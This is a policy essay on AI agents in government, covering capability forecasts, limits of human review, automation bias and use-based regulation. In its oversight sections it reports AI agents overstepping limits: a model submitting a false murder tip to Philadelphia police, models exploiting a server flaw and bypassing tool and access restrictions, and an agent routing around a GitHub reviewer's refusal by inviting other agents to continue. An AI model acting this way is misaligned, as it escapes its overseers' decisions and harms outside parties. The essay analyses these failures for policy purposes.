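The result measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might complete in an afternoon a task that takes a person 27 hours.

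A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR added GPT-5 to its time-horizon measurements in August 2025, the month China's State Council set its targets for agents and a few weeks after the White House published a plan that never mentions agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is about twelve times GPT-5's, and METR used harder tasks for the newer measurement.

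### Extending the trend

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach *T* hours in 3.6 × log₂(*T*/27) months. A 40-hour working week is a little over half a doubling away, or about two months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. Counting from METR's report, models would reach a week in late January 2027, a month in early September 2027 and a year around the start of October 2028.

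The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) found in January that revising its set of tasks shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled roughly every seven months.

| Doubling time | Months to a 40-hour week | Months to a 167-hour month | Months to a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 7.7 | 18 |
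| 3.6 months | 2.0 | 9.5 | 22 |
| 7 months | 4.0 | 18 | 43 |

Even in the slowest row, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2030, well before Canada's 2034 deadline. In the middle row, it would be nearly 600 hours, or three and a half months of work, in March 2028, when OpenAI wants to have its automated researcher. It would be about 18 working years at the start of 2030, but nobody has timed a person on an 18-year task, so that figure means very little. The extrapolation is useful for a year or two ahead, and most strategies last longer than that.

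Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's curve than on the recent part, because above 30 minutes he found a nearly straight-line relationship between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nobody knows whether that relationship holds for tasks that take months.

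Long time horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks, which is one reason it built harder tasks. In March, it had reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Estimates of the horizon can swing widely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, recalled guessing in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she decided her forecast was much too low. By November the best public figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

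The trend could also speed up, because the companies are using AI to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

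In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company has reached that point when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This is a harder test than OpenAI's supervised researcher, but they expect it to be met sooner.

### Clean tests and messy work

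A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to a welfare office. If β in METR's curve is 1, an illustrative value, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, or just under seven hours. For 99% success, the length falls to about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. If they do, agents will also become reliable on long tasks, but later.

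The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR compares a model to a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge, not to an expert who has worked in the same office for years. Its researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Training helps to explain the gap. Developers can reward a model automatically for code that runs or a proof that holds, but they can't quickly tell whether it has made a good decision about which research to pursue. Epoch AI, a research institute, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November report that require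 judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Epoch AI also tried six leading models, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% reliability, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times longer than those Google measured on its own. These multiples are rough because he had to convert one index of capability into another. OpenAI's figures also suggest, without any conversion, that benchmarks overstate horizons. If agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, their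 real horizon for that work is probably a few hours, not 27.

A gap of this size only delays the dates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-hour horizon on real work would grow to 27 hours in about a year, provided it grows as fast as the horizon on the benchmark. Naam argues that it doesn't, and that the gap has been widening.

### Salesmen with a decent record

AI companies gain from making their products sound imminent. Bellan noted that Altman announced his dates on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic was also winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf concluded that the public should take Amodei's warnings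 seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

Forecasters with a motive to exaggerate are likely to overstate, and past forecasts show by how much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, listed 12 prominent predictions in August 2026, of which five had come due and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

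Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reached a kinder verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by measuring how late the predictions were. He compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd put the figure at $100 billion by July.

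Todd also scored his own forecasting. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. He has an interest in the conclusion because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but anyone can check the public forecasts and outcomes.

The scorecard and Todd's study disagree less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the scorecard but as only slightly optimistic for Todd. By June 2026, for instance, Amodei could write that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies.

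Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. In September 2026, OpenAI restated its target of building an automated researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. If the rule holds over that longer period, which Todd has not shown, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. OpenAI delivered the intern on time. A government that wants to discount the companies' claims could reasonably plan for March 2031, three years before Canada's deadline.

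### Whether institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which fits METR's results.

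If they are right, the long dates in national strategies make sense. Firms take years to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and decide who approves what, and 2034 may be a fair guess at when they will finish. Most people would use AI as a chatbot or an assistant for some time, so describing AI as a tool would stay accurate for most uses even while laboratories ran thousands of agents.

OpenAI's account of its own research staff is the best available evidence of how quickly an organisation can change. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. However, OpenAI makes the agents, employs programmers and works largely on tasks that a computer can check, advantages that a county council lacks. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time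 and become the new bottleneck, and a county council has more of these tasks.

Slow adoption protects an institution less than this suggests, because an agent can reach an office that has never bought one. The welfare office in the benefits appeal received a complaint from an agent because the claimant used one, regardless of the office's own plans for AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge governments to reform institutions and build resilience across society, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. A strategy that sets targets only for adoption doesn't prepare an office for agents that other people send.

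### Governments that discount the roadmaps

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks most governments outside the United States and China underrate how fast AI is improving. He calls these countries middle powers, roughly the G20 without those two, and considers Britain the best informed of them. His main evidence in *The Awareness Gap* is their muted response to the Biden administration's rules on exporting advanced chips, which sorted countries into tiers and would have capped how much computing power many could buy. He thinks a government that grasped where AI was heading would have protested or bargained. The United Arab Emirates did bargain, and Leicht writes that the Trump administration's immediate reason for scrapping the rules was an export deal with the Emirates that the rules would have blocked. He adds that officials were still designing a replacement when he wrote.

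He expects the unprepared countries to suffer in one of three ways. They may accept Chinese infrastructure on poor terms, try to obstruct AI progress elsewhere, or lose jobs and tax revenue to AI without gaining its benefits. He doubts that a single shock will prompt them to act, because decline would come gradually.

The muted response is weak evidence of ignorance, since diplomats could have objected in private or decided that the rules would not last. A government may also know the roadmaps well but not believe them. Leicht reports that visits from AI laboratory heads have made many European policymakers more suspicious, because they assume the visitors are selling something. He therefore wants the advice to come from local experts and American officials whom allied governments already trust.

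Independent measurements such as METR's should help with that kind of suspicion, since METR has no model to sell. But good information does not always change what a government publishes. Britain's progress report left out agents even though officials had their own model tests.

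## The assumption that a person starts and supervises the work

A government can misjudge a laboratory's timeline without much harm if a person stays in charge of whatever the laboratory releases. This requires the person to start the action, know what the system is doing, understand it, have time to respond and be able to stop it. A chatbot meets all five conditions with almost no deliberate design, because it acts only when someone types and its output stays on the screen until someone copies it. An agent can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

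Several provisions depend on these conditions. Some are promises in a national AI strategy, and others are laws that stand behind the strategies.

| Provision | Status | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Courses in AI skills and literacy | Promised in Britain and Canada | Judge an output before relying on it |
| Notices that someone is dealing with an AI | EU law since 2 August 2026 | Be present when the AI acts, and read the notice |
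| Rules on automated decisions | UK law, revised on 5 February 2026 | Learn of a decision and ask an official to look at it again |
| A "human-in-the-loop" in government | Promised in Canada | See each meaningful decision in time to change it |
| Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight | EU law, but not applicable until 2 December 2027 | Monitor, override and halt the system |

### One instruction, many starts

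The claimant in the benefits appeal started her agent once, and an automatic email and a missed deadline set off its later steps. She had given the agent a standing instruction, which stays in force until somebody cancels it. The welfare office kept triggering that instruction without knowing it existed.

If a person tells an agent to check her benefits account every Monday, it will run 52 times a year on one request, which she may have forgotten by the spring. Agents that start other agents can turn one request into many runs within an afternoon. Suppose an agent splits a job among three others, each of those splits its share among three more, and each of those does the same. Forty agents have then worked on the job (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and a person started only one of them. The other 39 followed instructions that software wrote and no person had read.

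According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a regulatory bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Information Commissioner's Office expects information to become harder to trace as agents pass it among themselves, which makes it harder for people to see, correct or erase what organisations hold about them.

Letting a system start work on its own does little damage if people supervise it well, as with CHARTWatch in the Toronto hospital. But supervision tends to weaken when people no longer start the work. A person who asks for something waits for the result and looks at it, whereas someone whose agent is triggered by an incoming email has no particular reason to look.

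AI skills courses, such as Canada's lessons for students, are mostly designed for someone who waits for an answer and can check it before using it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required developers and deployers to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. When the European Commission proposed loosening the act, the two EU data protection bodies recommended keeping that duty, Osborne Clarke reports.

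### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model indicated on the site's form that the sender might have information about a murder listed there. Anthropic had told the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

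CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that the police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after the model sent the form. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reported that Anthropic had taken more than two months to discover the tip.

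Someone at Anthropic started the run, but no person chose the police website, and apparently no one was watching when the model submitted the form. By the time anyone understood what had happened, it was too late to stop it.

A notice that the sender was an AI would not have helped much either. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. EU lawmakers did not change the date this rule takes effect when they postponed other parts of the act, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. European law does not govern a police website in Philadelphia, but an agent could do the same thing to one in Lyon. A notice works when a person is there to see it at the moment of contact. Nobody reads a web form submission until later, if at all,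 and few forms have a field for whether the sender is software.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

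Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than earlier incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems. Fortune reported that the company described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task within a restriction works around it instead of stopping. This matters for human oversight because the restriction is often the only decision a person has made about an agent's work, and an agent that gets around it is then working without any human decision.

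Anthropic found the cases during a review that began in July. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Syzov, 2026), the company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. It also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for searching the web and operating a computer, the skills an office agent uses most.

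The tip ended up as spam, so "minimal" is a fair word for its consequences, but the episode is more worrying as evidence about supervision. Anthropic built the model, ran it, kept records of what it did and employs people to look for this sort of behaviour. A county council renting an agent from a supplier would have none of those advantages.

### Fifty agents and one official

Suppose an official needs two minutes to read an action that an agent proposes, check it against the file, and approve or refuse it. She can review 210 actions in a seven-hour day. If her office runs fifty agents and each proposes 300 actions a day, she can review only 1.4% of the 15,000 total. Reviewing them all would take 72 officials who did nothing else. If she tried to do it alone, she would have 1.7 seconds for each action.

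The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change considerably. Many of an agent's actions are harmless, such as opening a file or searching a page. If only one in twenty affects anything outside the agent, by sending, paying or deleting something, that leaves 750 actions, and the official still sees only 28% of them.

She could do far better by approving plans instead of single actions. Approving one plan for each agent each morning would mean 50 approvals, which would take an hour and forty minutes. But agents work out many of their steps only after they have read the files. The claimant would probably have approved a plan to "obtain the missing clinic report", and the agent would still have sent the clinic's whole file.

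Alternatively, she could check a random sample. If an agent makes one disastrous mistake, the chance that it falls into a 1.4% sample is 1.4%. If agents make the same mistake *n* times, the chance that she sees it at least once is

1 − 0.986ⁿ

The chance that sampling catches a repeated fault at least once reaches about a half after 50 repetitions and 95% after 213. Sampling therefore works well for faults that recur, such as agents misreading the same box on a form, but it is very unlikely to catch a single email sent to the wrong person.

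Real volumes can be much larger. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what its models had done, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an agent carried out this first search and missed some transcripts that should have been included. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

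Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At two minutes each, a person would have needed about 200 working years to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

At that scale only AI can do the reading. It may do it well, but it can also miss things, as it did in the first search. People found that gap only because an outside evaluator had a right to see the records. Canada's promise of a human in the loop describes a person reading decisions, and doesn't cover a person reading one AI system's report on another.

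### How reviewers treat machine output

Even a small sample would be very useful if the reviewer judged it independently, but experiments suggest that people lean towards the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced a little under half.

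These were specialists doing the task they had trained for, one scan at a time. A planning officer or benefits clerk approving an agent's work would usually have less training for the job and a longer queue.

The evidence on agents is less controlled. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved about thirteen requests for every one they refused will reasonably expect the next to be fine, which makes a bad one easy to miss.

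However, another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that new users of the same agent let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. Programmers can do that because they can read what the agent is writing and run the result. Most officials could not monitor an agent's work on fifty case files in the same way.

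Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty systems seem legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. None of the five strategies calls for such evidence.

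In Britain, poor human review can also change the legal status of a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when no person was meaningfully involved. Osborne Clarke explains that organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions this way since February 2026, but they must inform the person affected, let them put their case, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health data in a disability benefit claim, face tighter conditions.

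An official who gives each case 1.7 seconds is probably not meaningfully involved. The welfare office could therefore owe the claimant all of these safeguards even though it sincerely believes that a person decided her case. The safeguards also involve a person only after the decision, and mostly only if the claimant asks. They suit someone who has received a refusal letter and understands it, but do little for someone who never learns that software left a document out of her file.

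### Refusing and stopping

A reviewer who notices a bad action can refuse it, but the agent may carry on. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*.

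One of the 17 involved GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A human reviewer there rejected an agent's submission. The agent then posted a public summary of its progress and invited other automated systems to continue. A separate agent later found the summary and used it to carry on the work.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and relaxed some of their safety protections, so the case is poor evidence of how often a commercial product would behave this way. It is better evidence of what a refusal can achieve. The reviewer could control what entered the project but not the agent, and any official who receives a form filled in by someone else's agent is in the same position.

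The agent's operator can switch off the running program, but that doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or remove a message it has left where another program will read it. A stop control for agents would have to reach every agent that the first one started or instructed, so somebody would have to keep a list of them.

### Article 14 and its date

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of these provisions. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article also warns of automation bias, which Dratsch's radiologists showed, and makes the strength of oversight depend on the system's level of autonomy.

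Much of this suits agents better than the phrase "human in the loop" does. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a deployer could comply by monitoring the agent well, limiting what it may do and being able to halt it quickly. A court would have to decide whether a person who sees 1.4% of the actions is "effectively" overseeing the agent. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weaker remedy than the article's drafters may have hoped, since radiologists presumably know that machines make mistakes.

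The article covers only high-risk systems, most of which appear on a list covering eight areas. The list includes software that a welfare office uses to judge who is eligible for benefits, but not an agent that handles the same paperwork for the claimant.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Council and the Parliament set these dates on 29 May 2026 in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the bodies are still working on the others.

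According to Mills, the delay for the listed systems is 16 months, and the duties, including human oversight, are unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on a legal blog, calls the reform more cosmetic than real and complains that it only gives Brussels more time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thought it demanded too little could make the same complaint about the delay, because the technology will advance in the meantime. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer by the day Article 14 first applies.

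The standards bodies are still writing the documents that will settle what oversight means in practice, so the delay could let them cover the agents that now exist.

### Utah's shrinking reviews

Utah has taken another approach, reducing human review as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the system's decisions after it has made them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

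The first stage is practical because it has an end point. At two minutes each, 100 approvals take 200 minutes, less than half of one official's day. Later stages use the results of earlier ones. If reviewers check *n* cases and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That means below 3% after 100 cases without errors, and below 0.6% after 500.

That calculation assumes that the physicians would notice an error, which the mammography results make doubtful. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 500. They probably do for one skin condition and a short list of creams and gels. A benefits agent is harder to certify in this way, because a hundred well-handled appeals are little evidence of whether the agent will write to a politician during the next one. A new version of the model would also make the old count less informative.

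Sampling, the last stage, is bad at catching rare, serious errors. Utah limits those errors by restricting the list of treatments, so the restriction matters more as fewer cases are reviewed. A government copying the design for a riskier service would also need a rule that physicians or officials return to approving each case when the weekly sample turns up errors or the supplier changes the model.

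The Utah scheme has the advantage of being more specific than a general promise to keep a human in the loop. Anyone can work out how many cases a physician will see, when, and with what power to change the outcome.

### Control at the moment of delegation

Defenders of the tool framing can accept all of this and still deny that people have lost control. People choose an agent's objective, tools and permissions, so they still initiate the work, but at an earlier point. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes agents this way, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. Employers have long delegated like this. A manager who sends a buyer to a trade fair with a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers does not expect to approve each deal, and nobody thinks she has lost control of purchasing.

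Fenoglio (2026) gives the reply a philosophical basis in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that responsibility belongs to those who can make commitments, face challenges to them and bear the consequences. In his view, language models take no part in that practice, however capable they become, so responsibility stays with people and alignment becomes "constraint engineering within human institutions". He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

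The Philadelphia tip partly supports the reply. People at Anthropic designed the evaluation, had it pick web pages at random and left the model able to submit forms. The tip could not have happened if they had let the model read pages but not submit anything. When Anthropic decided there was a problem, it changed a permission by cutting off internet access, an old method of controlling machines that works well.

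People do not set every objective that an agent pursues. A model at Anthropic itself generated the task of reporting a murder, which nobody there had intended, under an instruction broad enough to cover both ordering a pizza and contacting the police. An objective gives a person control only to the extent that it rules things out. "Get the decision reversed" rules out very little, unlike Utah's short list of treatments, which rules out nearly everything. Permissions can restrict an agent when its objective does not, but only if the agent cannot get around them, and two of Anthropic's four kinds of incident involved a model getting around a limit.

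Fenoglio explains why a person ought to answer for what an agent does. His argument doesn't establish whether that person could have known about the action or prevented it, which is the question a welfare office faces. It also doesn't settle who pays for the harm.

Ommundsen's *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, written for the World Economic Forum, shows how far the familiar language of human oversight can stretch. She imagines a citizen applying for housing benefit at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, agents have verified the documents, three agencies have assessed eligibility and the application has gone through, without any employee logging in. She later recommends keeping people "meaningfully in the loop". Her example fits that advice if the loop includes the officials who wrote the eligibility rules and set the agents' limits months before. That meaning is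 defensible, but a citizen who hears that there is a human in the loop will picture someone reading her form.

If people now exercise control when they delegate a task, they need help at that point, when they know least. The claimant had to set her agent's limits before she knew that the clinic's report was missing, or that the agent might involve her member of parliament. An official setting up fifty agents has to set limits in advance for thousands of cases. Most of the provisions in the table take effect later, when there is an output to read, a notice to display or a decision to contest. The OECD working group, whose members come from governments, thinks that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

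Delegation also needs an end date. After the claimant wins her appeal, the agent still has access to her email and benefits account, and her instruction stays in force unless she remembers to cancel it. The next routine letter from the welfare office could start the agent again.

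## The assumption that each use of AI has a known task

An official who sets an agent's limits in advance has to know what the agent will be doing. Most AI policy also depends on knowing this. Governments cannot inspect every AI system, so they ask what each one is for, set strict rules for uses that could seriously hurt people, and mostly leave the rest alone. This approach works when each use is a bounded task.

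### Sorting AI by its use

The AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. It places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or judging who is eligible for benefits. EU lawmakers this year postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of chatbots and similar systems mainly have to make clear what those systems are, and most other products carry no new duties.

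A product's risk level depends on its "intended purpose". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this means the use the developer intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the product is high-risk, and national authorities supervise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

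The United States has no general AI law, but its government also sorts AI by use. Since 2020 most federal agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses, and the 2024 lists had more than 1,700 entries in total. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. They must test these systems before deploying them, assess their effects and keep monitoring them.

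A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In the EU version, the company and the regulator first agree on a plan covering the objectives, methods and timetable. Each member state was due to have a sandbox by August 2026, but European Parliament Research gives the amended deadline as 2 August 2027. The White House also recommended sandboxes in its 2025 plan. Governments also run pilots in a single service, such as Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions, and test products on sample cases before buying them.

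| Mechanism | What officials examine | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act risk level | The use that the developer describes | Customers will use the product as described |
| American inventory | The use that the agency describes | The entry stays accurate until the next update |
| Regulatory sandbox | A trial that follows an agreed plan | The product will do the same work after the trial |
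| Pilot in one service | Results for one group of people | Later cases will resemble the early ones |
| Test before purchase | Performance on sample cases | The sample contains the situations that matter |

### One entry in an American inventory

The Social Security Administration, which runs the main American disability benefits, has listed a system called Quick Disability Determinations in its inventory. The system uses a model based on past cases to screen new applications and flag those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get, so that staff can deal with them sooner.

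An overseer can learn a great deal from a few lines like these. The software takes in applications and flags the ones it identifies as strong. If it flags a weak case, an examiner looks at it earlier than necessary and can still refuse it. If it misses a strong case, a sick person waits in the ordinary queue. The overseer can run the software on old applications, count the strong cases it misses, and check whether it misses them more often for some groups of people than for others.

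Suppose the agency replaced this system with an agent and told it to speed up strong claims. The purpose in the entry would barely change, but the agent might notice that a clinic's report was missing, write to the clinic, search the claimant's earlier files and start another agent to chase the reply. The overseer would not learn from the entry which records the agent could open, whom it could contact or what it would do if the clinic refused. Labelling the system as agentic would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't provide those details.

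The public could still learn from the inventory that the system exists and which agency to ask about it. This is useful, especially to people who would otherwise never know that software had handled their claims.

### When the agent picks the steps

Suppose a company rents an agent to schedule job interviews. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes ranking applicants but not scheduling. If a manager types "set up interviews with the five best applicants", the agent has to read and rank 200 CVs before it can schedule the interviews. This ordinary request puts the product to a high-risk use, even though nobody has changed its settings or instructions.

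An agent can move between sectors just as easily. In the benefits appeal, the agent handled medical records, researched tribunal rulings and wrote to a politician, all for one claimant. A health regulator running a pilot would have seen only the work on the medical records.

Osmond and Jego call the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its foundational flaw, because an agent's intermediate actions are "inherently unforeseeable" by the developer. That goes too far, since a developer can foresee that an email agent will sometimes write to the wrong person, even without knowing when or to whom, and a rule can be based on that foresight. Their argument is stronger against an inspector who wants to review the agent's steps in advance.

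The European Commission has tried to deal with products that have many uses. If a developer presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. Adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category either, because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, oversight is a duty that applies to high-risk systems.

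This rules out the easiest way to avoid the high-risk duties, but the developer of a general office agent still faces an awkward choice. The developer can accept those duties for a product used mostly to book rooms. If most developers do so, the category will cover nearly every capable agent and no longer help inspectors decide where to look. Or the developer can exclude recruitment, credit, benefits and the other listed uses in all of its materials. That exclusion works only if something stops the interview agent when it starts to rank the CVs.

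An agent's abilities also depend on what it is connected to. A model that could only summarise letters can pay invoices once someone links it to the company's bank account. Under the Commission's guidelines, high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the act only if their designs later change significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 regardless. A new connection can matter more than a new model, but it isn't obvious that connecting an agent to a bank changes the agent's design.

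Testing an agent before purchase has a related weakness. If an agent has three options at each of ten points in a case, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes, and a buyer who runs 500 trial cases will see less than 1% of them. That overstates the difficulty, because an agent will rarely take most of those routes and many lead to the same result. A driving test also covers only some roads, but roads stay much the same afterwards, whereas an agent will meet redesigned websites, other people's agents and instructions that nobody tested.

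### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are also harder to complete without a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *n* steps of a job right is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that completes 90% of ten-step jobs would, with the same success rate per step, complete only about a third of hundred-step jobs. A welfare office that tests it only on ten-step jobs may therefore think it is closer to ready than it is.

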